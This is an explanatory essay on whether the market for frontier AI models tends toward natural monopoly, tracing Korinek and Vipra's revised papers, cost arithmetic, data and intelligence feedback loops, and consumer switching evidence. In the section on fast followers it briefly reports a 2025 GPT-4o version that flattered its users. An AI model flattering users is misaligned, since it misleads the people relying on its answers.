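# Korinek and Vipra on market concentration in AI: the natural-monopoly argument for frontier models

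## The two papers and how their conclusion changed

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. The textbook example is a water network, where a second set of pipes under the same street would add great expense without supplying more water. In September 2023 Jai Vipra, a policy researcher on a fellowship from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, argued that the market for the most capable AI models tends toward natural monopoly, because training such a model is expensive and serving one more user is cheap. Within fourteen months they had rewritten the paper. The new version described fierce competition among the leading developers and treated monopoly as something that might come later.

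The text went through five versions. Vipra and Korinek (2023) published the first, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, as a working paper of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They took a shorter draft with the same title to a panel meeting of the journal *Economic Policy* in Brussels in April 2024 (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). In October 2024 they issued a revision, retitled *Concentrating Intelligence*, through the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), a New York foundation that had given Korinek a grant (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). They updated it in November for the working paper series of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), and the final article came out in *Economic Policy* in January 2025 (Korinek and Vipra, 2025).

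Brookings published only the 2023 text, though *Concentrating Intelligence* is sometimes mistaken for a Brookings paper. The mistake is easy to make, since Korinek's CV lists Brookings fellowships from 2021 to 2024/25 (Korinek 2025). The two texts differ on the main point, so anyone who cites the later one for the claim that AI already tends to natural monopoly is citing the wrong paper.

Brookings takes money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, though it states that donors did not influence the findings. Korinek joined an economic advisory council at the AI developer Anthropic in 2025. In March 2026, as Campus Technology reported in *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026), Anthropic named him to the economics team of its new research institute, on leave from the University of Virginia. He had finished the working papers by then, but Anthropic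 is one of the four leading labs they cover.

### How developers make and sell a foundation model

Both papers concern foundation models, large AI models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many uses. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT. Developers first create a foundation model through pre-training, in which they run vast quantities of text through the model on specialised chips and adjust it until it predicts text well. Fine-tuning then fits the model to a particular job by training it further on a smaller, usually labelled dataset. In the authors' example, a hospital group could fine-tune GPT-4 on its own records of past treatment.

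Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and it is mostly what customers pay for. Some subscribe to a chatbot, and businesses that send requests from their own software pay by the amount of text. A few developers, especially Meta, let anyone download a model and run it for free.

Pre-training is a fixed cost, so the firm pays the same amount whether a thousand or a hundred million people use the model. Fine-tuning adds a smaller fixed cost for each area of use. The marginal cost is the cost of answering one more request. If several firms each train a large model for the same tasks, they duplicate the large fixed cost of pre-training. For this reason, Vipra and Korinek wrote in a 2023 footnote that a single producer would be efficient, but added that it would also hold substantial market power.

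That power is limited if the market is contestable, meaning that a rival could enter quickly, because the threat of entry gives even a sole supplier reason to keep prices down. A market can be both a natural monopoly and contestable, which is why Korinek and Vipra asked regulators in 2023 to protect the possibility of entry rather than settle on a number of firms.

### The market in 2023

In mid-2023 OpenAI was the clear leader. It had released GPT-4 in March, and ChatGPT was a commercial success. Vipra and Korinek counted Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the other makers of frontier models, the most capable foundation models at the time. They judged the market highly concentrated based on visits to chatbot websites and company valuations.

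Korinek and Vipra saw a lively market behind the frontier. Meta had just released Llama 2 free for commercial use, Falcon and BLOOM were also free, and outside researchers were producing many fine-tuned versions of Meta's models. Korinek and Vipra expected the division between frontier models and the rest to last, because frontier work needed the newest chips and the few engineers who knew how to use them at scale, while older chips and a much larger pool of engineers were enough for less advanced models. They were arguing in part against a leaked memo of May 2023, in which a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had lasting protection against newcomers.

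In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra recalled a market in which GPT-4 alone had "a significant technological lead". But their original paper said Google's PaLM 2 had capabilities close to GPT-4's, so the market did change between the two papers, but somewhat less than they later suggested.

The panel draft of April 2024 described a market with two leaders. It ranked models by their scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem-solving across 57 subjects, using results gathered in February. GPT-4 scored 90.1 and Google's Gemini Ultra 90.0; the next model, from the French firm Mistral, scored 81.2, and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 78.5. Korinek and Vipra already called the rivalry between the top two fierce, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models, but they doubted whether newcomers such as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could compete at that level. The market changed before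 the journal published the paper. Anthropic briefly took first place on another widely used ranking in March, before the panel had met.

### Four leaders within 54 points

The later versions rely on that other ranking, the LMSYS leaderboard. A user sends a request, two models answer, and the user picks the better answer. A rating system borrowed from chess turns these votes into scores. Korinek and Vipra reported that by November 2024, 16 labs had models that scored above the original GPT-4, up from 14 a month earlier.

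The gap between two scores gives the chance that one model beats the other on a given request:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

Here Δ is A's score minus B's. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of winning. OpenAI's best model scored 1340 and Google DeepMind's 1303, so Δ is 37. Dividing by 400 gives 0.0925, 10 to the power of −0.0925 is about 0.808, and 1 divided by 1 + 0.808 is about 0.553. The leading model would therefore win about 55 in 100 comparisons against the runner-up. The table applies the same formula to the other scores in the NBER paper.

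| Model | Developer | Score, November 2024 | Chance that ChatGPT-4o beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | OpenAI | 1340 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 1303 | 55.3% |
| Grok-2 | xAI | 1290 | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 1286 | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 1267 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4, original version | OpenAI | 1186 | 70.8% |

Korinek and Vipra conclude that the leading models are "close substitutes", meaning that a buyer could readily take one in place of another. That seems right for everyday chat but less certain for specialised work, because a win rate averages over whatever users happen to ask. Two models can win equally often on easy requests while one is much better at hard ones, and a customer with hard requests would not treat them as interchangeable. The scores also change quickly. Korinek and Vipra recorded a gap of 16 points between first and second place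 in mid-September, and by early November the gap had more than doubled.

Spending was far more concentrated than capability. In 2023, 39% of all spending on generative AI went to OpenAI's own products and another 30% to Microsoft products running OpenAI's models, for a total of 69% to a single family of models. Google DeepMind received 7%. These figures, from the market research firm IoT Analytics, describe the end of 2023, almost a year before the scores in the table, so they can't show that revenue stayed concentrated after capability had converged. For that, Korinek and Vipra rely on their own statement that OpenAI still led in users and revenue in November 2024. A funding round that October, which valued the company at $157 billion, is consistent with their statement. Spending shares also leave out the use of free models, so Llama could have had millions of users without appearing in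 them.

### What changed in the claim

The shift is clearest in the abstracts. According to the September 2023 abstract, the most capable models "will have a tendency towards natural monopoly". In the April 2024 abstract, the tendency is only "towards concentration". In the autumn 2024 version, economies of scale and scope (the savings from serving more users and more uses with one model) "may create a tendency towards greater market concentration in the future". The 2025 journal abstract uses the earlier term again, adding "natural monopolies" to the possible future outcomes.

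The reasoning also changed. In 2023 Korinek and Vipra argued that the frontier tended towards natural monopoly because training was expensive and serving was cheap. In the NBER version they argue that training costs are rising so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers, which they call "a growing force towards natural monopoly". But the market is growing too, which makes room for more developers, and they say it is unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

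The evidence of 2024 overturned less of the 2023 argument than the count of 16 labs suggests. Vipra and Korinek had written that computing costs were "not high enough to deter entry for long" at the level of performance models had then reached, and they thought the serious barrier was to building something better. The 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4, whose performance is a fixed threshold, and this is roughly what Vipra and Korinek had predicted for the market behind the frontier. At the frontier itself, they named three labs in 2023 and four in 2024, and a market with four leading suppliers is still concentrated by most ordinary standards.

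Korinek and Vipra's prediction about prices held up poorly. In 2023 they thought a few dominant firms might be able to set the price of the leading models. By 2024 the leading firms were so evenly matched that Korinek and Vipra compared the market to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical goods undercut one another until price approaches marginal cost.

The revision is also inconsistent. In the abstract of the NBER paper, Korinek and Vipra write "may create a tendency", but in the conclusion they write that the market "exhibits a strong tendency toward concentration". They also softened their advice within a month. In October they wrote that antitrust authorities "should aim to prevent" market tipping (a slide from several competitors to one or a few) and vertical integration with large technology companies, but in November they wrote that authorities "may want to analyze"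 them. The later claim about concentration is easier to defend than the original but harder to test, since they give no date by which the tendency should have prevailed and no level of training cost at which it should become visible.

### Why the authors think the stakes are large

Generative AI was a $3 billion market in 2023, in a world economy of about $100 trillion. A monopoly of that size would trouble few people outside the industry, but Korinek and Vipra are concerned with how large the market could become. They cite forecasts by banks and consultancies that the technology may underpin 7 to 10% of world output within a decade. They then consider what would happen if OpenAI and other labs reached their stated goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any cognitive task a human can. Such a system could do any office job and, with suitable machinery, most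 other jobs, so the market for foundation models would be the entire economy. Korinek and Vipra call this scenario speculative. They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that generative AI will add only 0.07% a year to growth over the coming decade. If he is right, they say, concentration in AI will be "a footnote in economic history".

Korinek and Vipra also consider the power that a large market could give AI firms. In 2023 they worried mainly that firms with so much at stake would spend heavily on lobbying to shape the rules that bind them. *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's press summary of the April draft, went further and described a future in which one or two providers control much of the economy and steer regulation to their own benefit. The October version added the broadest claim, that whoever controls AGI in a concentrated market would gain economic, social and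 political power on an unprecedented scale. Competition policy would then serve both to keep prices down and to prevent any one company from becoming too powerful to check.

The authors assert this last step more than they argue it, though the 2023 paper supplies part of the mechanism. A provider can cut off any customer at will, and that threat gives it great leverage once many businesses depend on its model. A firm that sells to every industry would also have a large lobbying budget, so it could turn market share into political influence fairly directly. This still requires that AGI arrives and that few firms control it, and the arrival of AGI may make such concentration less likely. A market as large as the whole economy could pay for many expensive training runs, and Vipra and Korinek granted in 2023 that its size might leave room for more than one producer. The number of producers it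 could support depends on how fast training costs grow compared with the revenue a model can earn.

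## Training costs, serving costs and natural monopoly

The argument for natural monopoly rests on three costs: a high cost for pre-training, a lower cost for each round of fine-tuning, and a low cost for each request. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek cited an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4. In the later version, they cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing cost of Gemini Ultra, Google DeepMind's 2023 model, was $130 million. For the cost of inference, they used OpenAI's price for GPT-4o, $1 per 100,000 tokens, which they thought was close to the company's own cost. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

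### Average cost at different volumes

Leaving fine-tuning aside, the average cost of a million tokens is

$$AC(q) = \frac{F}{q} + c$$

where F is the cost of training, q is the number of tokens sold, in millions, and c is the marginal cost, here $10 per million tokens. Korinek and Vipra don't combine their figures in this way. F comes from Google and c from OpenAI, so the results show only rough magnitudes. At one trillion tokens, each million carries $130 of training cost, and the average is $140. At 100 trillion it carries $1.30, and the average is $11.30.

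| Tokens sold | Average cost per million, F = $130 million | Average cost per million, F = $630 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | $140.00 | $640.00 |
| 10 trillion | $23.00 | $73.00 |
| 100 trillion | $11.30 | $16.30 |
| 1,000 trillion | $10.13 | $10.63 |

The last column uses another Epoch estimate, the cost of Gemini given in the April draft of Korinek and Vipra (2024). The two estimates differ almost fivefold, which shows how little outsiders know about F. Such estimates usually count only the final training run and leave out the trial runs before it, so the true cost is probably higher.

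Most of the savings from scale come early. A lab that grows from one trillion tokens to 100 trillion cuts its average cost by 92%, but the next tenfold increase saves only 10%. If two labs split 100 trillion tokens evenly, each has an average cost of $12.60, about 12% more than a single lab would have. A large rival is therefore at only a small cost disadvantage, while a newcomer that sells one trillion tokens has an average cost twelve times the leader's. This is what Vipra and Korinek meant when they called economies of scale a barrier to entry.

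### One model for many uses

The same model can plan a holiday, check computer code and give health advice. If ten uses each needed a separately trained model of Gemini Ultra's size, at $130 million each, training would cost $1.3 billion. A lab that trains one model for all ten uses pays $130 million plus the cost of ten rounds of fine-tuning. Korinek and Vipra expect these economies of scope to be very large.

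Economies of scope are smaller than the example suggests wherever a specialist can manage with a smaller, cheaper model. They are also limited by data, because a hospital group already owns the patient records it needs for fine-tuning, whereas a lab entering healthcare itself would have to buy them. Vipra and Korinek concluded in 2023 that labs might struggle to replace the firms that use their models. Economies of scope therefore favour a single supplier of the general model much more than a single supplier of everything other firms build on it.

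### The formal test

Economists have an exact test for natural monopoly. Let C(Q) be the total cost of producing output Q. The market is a natural monopoly if

$$C(Q) < C(q_1) + C(q_2)$$

for every way of splitting Q into two parts. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, take this test from a 1977 article by the economist William Baumol. With the costs above, one lab pays F + cQ and two labs pay 2F + cQ between them, so a single lab always saves exactly F. That is the duplicated training cost in Vipra and Korinek's 2023 footnote.

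The test is very easy to pass, since any product with a one-off cost and a constant cost per copy passes it, including every novel and film. Publishing is still not a monopoly, because readers want different novels and a second novel does not wastefully duplicate the first. The argument for AI depends on whether the leading models are as interchangeable as tap water from two companies, and on whether the cost per copy, c, stays constant as output grows. Korinek and Vipra argue from the general shape of the costs and do not estimate a cost function for any lab.

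Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk of RAND, a US research institute, approached the question more systematically in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024). They set general criteria for natural monopoly, described how developers produce a foundation model, adapted the criteria to that process and applied them to the market at the time. An online outline of the study lists five criteria: a homogeneous product, economies of scale, sunk costs, network effects and economies of scope. Schmid and his colleagues classed training compute, data and research as fixed costs, and inference as a less significant variable cost.

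Two of these criteria, homogeneity and sunk costs, go beyond the cost formula. Novels are not homogeneous, and AI models are only partly so, since they are close substitutes for everyday chat but perhaps not for specialist work. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't get back if it leaves the market. Training costs are almost entirely sunk because few customers will pay for a model that rivals have overtaken, whereas chips keep some value because their owner can rent them out.

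### Training costs against the size of the market

A fixed cost of $130 million would leave room for many developers in a large market. Korinek and Vipra therefore base their later argument on how fast costs have grown. Over 15 years, the computing power used to train frontier models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. Chips became cheaper, so spending grew more slowly, by a factor of 3.09 a year.

A textbook model, which is not the authors' own, shows how quickly such growth would thin out the developers in a market that stood still. Suppose that labs sell identical output, that each decides how much to produce, and that the price settles where buyers take it all. Economists call this Cournot competition. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, each of N labs earns S/(N + 1)² before it pays for training, where S measures the size of the market and equals four times what a monopolist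 would earn. New labs enter until these earnings only just cover F, so that

$$N = \sqrt{S/F} - 1$$

If S is 100 times F, the market supports nine labs. If F triples and S doesn't change, the formula gives 4.8, so the market supports four. If both triple, it still supports nine. If S stayed fixed and F grew 3.09-fold a year, the market would support only one lab after a little over two years.

The market has also grown very fast so far. Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's review of its filing for a stock market listing (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). At an annual rate, that is about 22 times the $3 billion value of the whole generative AI market in 2023. Growth of 3.09-fold a year would multiply training costs by about 30 over three years, and the other labs' sales come on top of Anthropic's,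 so revenue has roughly kept pace with the trend in training costs. But S depends on what remains of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and that remainder may have grown more slowly.

Korinek and Vipra also write that simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, but their own numbers give a later date. If the cost of training a model starts at $130 million in 2023 and grows 3.09-fold a year, it reaches about $350 billion in 2030 and passes $1 trillion after about eight years, in late 2031. The claim fits the April draft's older estimate better, since a cost starting at $630 million would pass $1 trillion after about six and a half years. In either case the trend can't last much longer, because four more years at the same rate would take the cost of one model to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy in 2023. Korinek and Vipra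 accept that growth in training costs must slow as they take up a larger part of the economy, though they add that advanced AI could make the economy grow faster.

### Why fierce price competition may not last

If the market works like Bertrand competition, as Korinek and Vipra suggested in 2024, prices close to marginal cost leave nothing to pay for training. Suppose two labs each spend $130 million on training, then sell 50 trillion tokens at their marginal cost of $10 per million. Each takes in $500 million, spends all of it on serving customers, and loses the $130 million. Goldstein and Salib make the same point with two ping-pong ball factories, each large enough to supply the world, which sell at marginal cost and never recover the cost of their buildings.

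Investors may cover such losses for years if they expect large profits later, but eventually some labs have to leave the market or find a way to charge more. Korinek and Vipra compare this to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where years of heavy losses ended in a shake-out and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. They suspect that rising training costs had already contributed to several takeovers in 2024. In one of them, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence. Fierce competition is therefore weaker evidence against natural monopoly than it seems, because a market may go through it before becoming concentrated.

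Anthropic's accounts fit this story for 2025 but much less well for 2026. The company had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 (Almazora 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Its operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 was only $1.26 billion, according to the private-company research firm Sacra, and Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter. A lab in a pure price war could not come this close to covering its research and training costs, so at least one of the leaders can charge well above marginal cost while several strong rivals remain.

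Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, doubt that training costs keep rivals out at all. They argue that the best model in the world is enormously expensive to train, but that an equally good one is cheap to train six months later. This is partly because performance follows a power law, so each further gain takes a multiple of the compute already used. If a model's error falls by 11% whenever its developer uses ten times the compute, a follower that accepts slightly more error saves 90% of the cost. Better training methods also lower the cost each year. Goldstein and Salib expect followers such as DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers of free models, to keep turning the leaders' advances into commodities.

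This is a good argument against a monopoly over AI in general, but Vipra and Korinek never predicted one. In 2023 they too expected strong competition behind the frontier. At the frontier, fast followers may even make concentration more likely. If a free model catches up within six months, a leader has only that long to recover its training costs, and fewer companies can do so. Goldstein and Salib partly accept this, since they argue that some market power may be worth tolerating for the sake of innovation. A sole leader would still have limited power over prices, because any customer who could wait six months would have a cheap alternative.

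### Compute, data and talent

A new developer needs chips as well as money. Korinek and Vipra cite a bank's estimate that in February 2024 Nvidia had 98% of the market for the graphics processors that data centres use for AI. A dominant chip supplier raises training costs for every lab that depends on it. The higher costs reduce the number of firms that can afford to compete but don't favour any one of them, unless the supplier gives some labs better access through investments or exclusive deals.

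Data was also scarce. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek cited a forecast that developers would run out of professionally edited text on the internet by 2024 and of all online text by 2040. By 2024, 79% of US news sites also blocked the programs that OpenAI used to collect text. These trends help companies such as Google and Meta, which own large stores of data. But developers can have models generate training text or practise in simulated environments, which Korinek and Vipra describe as replacing data with compute. A lab with enough chips can therefore get around part of the shortage, but this raises F.

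Skilled engineers take years to train, so higher pay doesn't produce more of them quickly. They prefer to work where there is plenty of compute and where other strong engineers already are, so a newcomer must pay extra to hire them. The universities that train new engineers are also losing people to industry. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

A rich enough newcomer could still overcome all three barriers. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had a model among the top three. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the frontier is contestable for anyone willing to spend enough. This suggests that scarce inputs would lead to a small group of very well-funded labs rather than a single one.

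### Is serving customers still cheap?

When Vipra and Korinek wrote their first paper, a typical chatbot request produced a short answer. Reasoning models now generate long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and agents call a model many times during a task. At $10 per million tokens, a 500-token reply costs half a cent, and an agent that uses two million tokens costs $20. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek already noted that low costs per request could mislead, and that a business needs to know how many requests it takes to replace a worker.

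An OECD index of quality-adjusted prices per token fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026). But agents can use orders of magnitude more tokens per task, according to the same paper. After an 80% fall in price, a task that needs ten times as many tokens costs twice as much as before.

Heavy use weakens the cost argument for a single producer because F, the amount one lab saves compared with two, becomes a smaller share of total costs. At 100 trillion tokens, the $130 million saving is about 12% of a single lab's costs, and at 1,000 trillion it is 1.3%. The advantage stays large only if training costs grow as fast as use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still described the cost per query as small compared with the upfront investment, which was the usual view before agents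 became common.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is 55 cents per dollar of sales. Sacra warns that this expense covers more than serving customers, so it gives only a rough upper limit on marginal cost. In the second quarter, revenue was 2.08 times the expense, so the computing cost of serving customers was at most 48 cents per dollar of sales. Before the filing became public, PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) had estimated a gross margin of about 44% for that quarter, which implies direct costs of 56 cents per dollar. That estimate was too pessimistic, unless direct costs other than compute were substantial.

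In the third quarter Anthropic's revenue was only 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure. Revenue rose by 45% from the previous quarter, so that spending rose by about 75%. The company blamed the fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. In the simple formula c is constant, but a lab that runs short of chips has to pay more for each additional request. A rival with spare chips could then serve the next customer more cheaply, and two labs might supply the market at a lower cost than one. The rival's advantage lasts only until the first lab has built or rented enough capacity.

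Anthropic is now securing that capacity years ahead. It plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026). Mowshowitz puts the company's total commitments at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the plans make sense only if sales keep growing quickly. If a lab must pay for its chips whether or not customers use them, much of its inference cost also becomes fixed rather than marginal, and it has a strong reason to cut prices to fill idle capacity.

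## How the market could tip to one firm

High training costs limit how many labs the market can support, but they don't determine whether those labs stay level or one pulls ahead. Korinek and Vipra warn that the market could tip to one firm because some advantages grow with a firm's size or lead. They again cite the digital platforms of the early 2000s as a precedent.

### Four forces from digital platforms

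Korinek and Vipra attribute the dominance of platforms to economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback loops and user inertia. They find economies of scale and scope similarly large for foundation models. But a platform could rely for years on software it had already built, whereas a frontier lab must keep paying for new and more expensive models to keep its position in the market.

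Network effects are much weaker. A product has a network effect when each new user makes it more valuable to the others, as on Facebook, where people join because their friends are there. ChatGPT doesn't get better for one user when a million others sign up. This could change if chatbots become platforms for other companies' applications, since developers prefer to build for platforms that already have many users.

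In a data feedback loop, more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Platforms use this data to make better matches, for example between adverts and readers. AI labs can train models on it, though Korinek and Vipra don't regard it as the main source of better models.

User inertia is the tendency to stay with a familiar product when a better one is available. Korinek and Vipra think it makes a dominant position much more stable, but they cite no figures for it. Data can add to inertia. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish between learning from many customers' pooled data and learning from one customer's repeated use. A chatbot that remembers a user's earlier requests learns in the second way, and a user who switches to another chatbot has to start again.

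### When extra data helps the follower

A data feedback loop can help a lagging firm, and so need not favour the leader, if the returns to extra data fall quickly enough. Korinek and Vipra report that the economist Joshua Gans showed this in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

When extra data brings diminishing returns, a follower can gain more than the leader even if it attracts fewer new users. Suppose, hypothetically, that a lab with D million users gets a benefit of D/(D + 5) from their data, on a scale from 0 to 1. A leader with 100 million users gets a benefit of 0.952, and a follower with 10 million gets 0.667. If the leader attracts another 10 million users and the follower only 1 million, the leader's benefit rises by 0.004 and the follower's by 0.021, about five times as much. If every user's data were worth the same, the leader would have gained ten times as much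 as the follower.

Ordinary network effects fade less. Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021) points out that a newcomer still adds value to a social network that is already large. Gans also concludes that market power in AI will depend heavily on whether firms can buy data from one another. A leader has little reason to sell data to a rival, so a market for it may not develop by itself.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, reach a darker conclusion. In their model, a lab's stock of useful data, D, grows with the number of requests it serves, Q, and shrinks as old data go out of date:

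$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \eta Q - \mu D$$

Here η is the useful data that each request yields and μ is the rate at which data lose their value. Zhang and Zhang argue that if η is high enough relative to μ, a small lead grows until one lab has the whole market. Their condition for this is

$$\frac{\eta Q}{\mu D}\cdot\theta\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\cdot\gamma(1-\alpha) > \delta$$

where θ measures how strongly customers favour better models, N is the number of labs, and γ(1 − α) measures how much extra data improves a model. On the right, δ is the extra rate at which a model loses value as it falls behind the leader's.

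The condition doesn't fit the rest of the model well. When the stock of data is steady, ηQ equals μD, so the first factor is 1 for any η and μ. With Zhang and Zhang's baseline values (θ = 2.5, N = 4, γ = 1.3, α = 0.35), the left side is about 1.58 and δ is 0.6. By this test their baseline market should tip, yet they describe it as below the threshold. They also treat δ as keeping the labs level, although in their simulation the same term drives laggards out of the market. A threshold between oligopoly and monopoly is still plausible, but the model can't reliably show which side of it the real market is on.

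### The intelligence feedback loop

Korinek and Vipra also describe a force toward concentration that platforms lacked. A lab with a better model than its rivals can use it to write code and do other research work, so the lab finishes its next model sooner, and that model speeds up work on the one after. Korinek and Vipra cite Google's 2024 announcement that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code as early evidence that models already do such work.

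The loop favours the leader only if the difficulty of further progress doesn't rise too fast. A simple calculation, which is not Korinek and Vipra's own, shows why. Suppose that two labs follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and that each new generation of models doubles the speed of a lab's research. The first generation takes 12 months. If the next is 1.5 times as hard to build, it takes 12 × 1.5 / 2, or 9 months, and the six-month gap grows from half a generation to two-thirds. If it is 2.5 times as hard, it takes 15 months, and the gap shrinks to two-fifths of a generation.

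| Rise in difficulty per generation | Time to build the fifth generation | What a six-month lead is then worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.8 months | 1.6 generations |
| 2 times | 12 months | 0.5 generations |
| 2.5 times | 29.3 months | 0.2 generations |

A follower that stays six months behind trails by half a generation at the start and by more than one and a half generations in the top row. Korinek and Vipra's extreme case is a model that can improve itself without human help. Progress could then accelerate into what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the first lab to get there could gain a large monopoly.

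Several things could weaken the loop. Faster coding doesn't shorten a training run that needs months on a fixed number of chips. Researchers change employers and take ideas with them. Once the leader sells access to its best model, rivals can use it in their own research, so the loop depends mainly on models the leader keeps for itself.

### Fast followers and the value of user data

Goldstein and Salib reject the idea that data will tip the market. They argue that extra user data brings diminishing returns and may do harm beyond some point. They cite a 2025 version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, which they take as a sign that OpenAI had trained it too much on user preferences.

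Goldstein and Salib also argue that labs now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Labs therefore need engineers who can build good problems and virtual environments more than they need users. Zhang and Zhang expect the opposite, because they count human feedback and synthetic data as inputs to the data loop. Goldstein and Salib have the stronger argument where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. They concede that user data might matter again for work such as an electrician's, which a model may have to learn by directing a person on site.

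Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, objects that market power comes increasingly from control over future data and less from the size of existing datasets. Her case study is Google's search monopoly. The objection is strongest for a company that already owns a popular search engine or office suite.

Goldstein and Salib give user data a minor role, as do Korinek and Vipra, so the two pairs are closer on this point than the title of Goldstein and Salib's essay suggests. But reinforcement learning may strengthen the intelligence feedback loop. If progress depends on engineers who build training environments, a lab whose models can do part of that work has an advantage that no amount of user data would offset.

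Fast followers are the more serious obstacle to tipping, but it is uncertain how cheaply they can follow. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a six-month-old model still costs 59% of what the original did, and the cost takes more than two years to fall to a tenth. Some followers have beaten the trend. GPT-4 cost over $100 million, so a model of the same standard should have cost about $16 million 21 months later. DeepSeek reported just over $5 million for a better one, though that figure leaves out earlier research. Even a low-cost follower threatens the leader only while a six-month lag means a small gap in capability, and the intelligence loop could widen that gap.

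### What paying consumers do

The best evidence on inertia comes from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses anonymised records of 114 billion credit and debit card transactions by 174 million US consumers between January 2021 and April 2026 to identify payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Its main analysis includes only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million people (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). One of the four researchers is a paid consultant to Fiserv, the payments company whose data they used.

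In April 2026 only 2.9% of these consumers paid for any of the four services, nearly all of them on plans of $30 a month or less. 2.4% paid for OpenAI's service and 0.5% for Anthropic's, so about five in six paying consumers were OpenAI customers. By this measure the consumer market is highly concentrated.

But only 20% to 45% of subscribers, depending on the provider, were still paying after a year. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), gives a figure of nearly 70% for Netflix and Spotify. It also states that switching to OpenAI or Anthropic rose by about 25% in the month when either released a stronger model. Low retention alone would be weak evidence of competition, because some customers may have given up on AI altogether rather than moved to a rival. The rise in switching around releases is stronger evidence.

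Egan and colleagues then estimated a model of demand to find out whether people pay for two services because they like AI in general or because one service makes the other more useful. They found that it was mostly because people like AI. Those who value OpenAI's product also tend to value Anthropic's, and a second subscription adds less as the services become more alike. Paying for several services is still common but has declined. This is a problem for Goldstein and Salib's further argument that differences in personality and skill will keep several labs in business, since consumers seem to care less and less about those differences.

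The estimated price elasticity is about −4.6, according to 凤凰网, so a price rise of 10% would cost a provider roughly 46% of its paying customers. A textbook rule turns this into a measure of pricing power. For a firm that sells one product and sets the most profitable price,

$$\frac{P - c}{P} = \frac{1}{4.6} \approx 0.22$$

where P is the price and c is the marginal cost. If the estimate describes the demand for a single provider's service, a $20 subscription would bring in about $4.35 more than it costs to supply. That is a real margin, but a small one for a company that also has to pay for training.

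The results are strong evidence against inertia as a cause of tipping. They give less reason to rule out the intelligence loop, because customers who switch readily to a better model would also switch readily to a firm that pulled far ahead. Egan and colleagues accept that a provider could gain market power if rivals couldn't match its quality. The decline in double subscriptions adds to this risk, since a customer who pays for only one service brings the runner-up no revenue.

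### Business customers

Egan and colleagues use card records, which leave out free accounts and company contracts. They cite estimates that consumers brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 but only about 20% of Anthropic's, so their study leaves out about four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue.

Companies may be slower to switch providers because they build models into their own software, train staff to use them and check each supplier's security. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, reports that the typical business software company kept 91% of its existing revenue over a year, though he warns that the figure isn't directly comparable. But companies often use several AI providers at once, according to survey data in *Contested Ground* (2025), probably to avoid being locked in as they were with earlier technologies.

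Many business uses also don't need the best model. The economist Demirer studied demand on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a service that offers many labs' models through one connection. When use is ranked by the model's intelligence, even the 90th percentile is well below the best model available. A lab that pulled ahead at the frontier would not automatically win this demand, at least while cheaper models were good enough.

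### Rivals keeping pace in 2026

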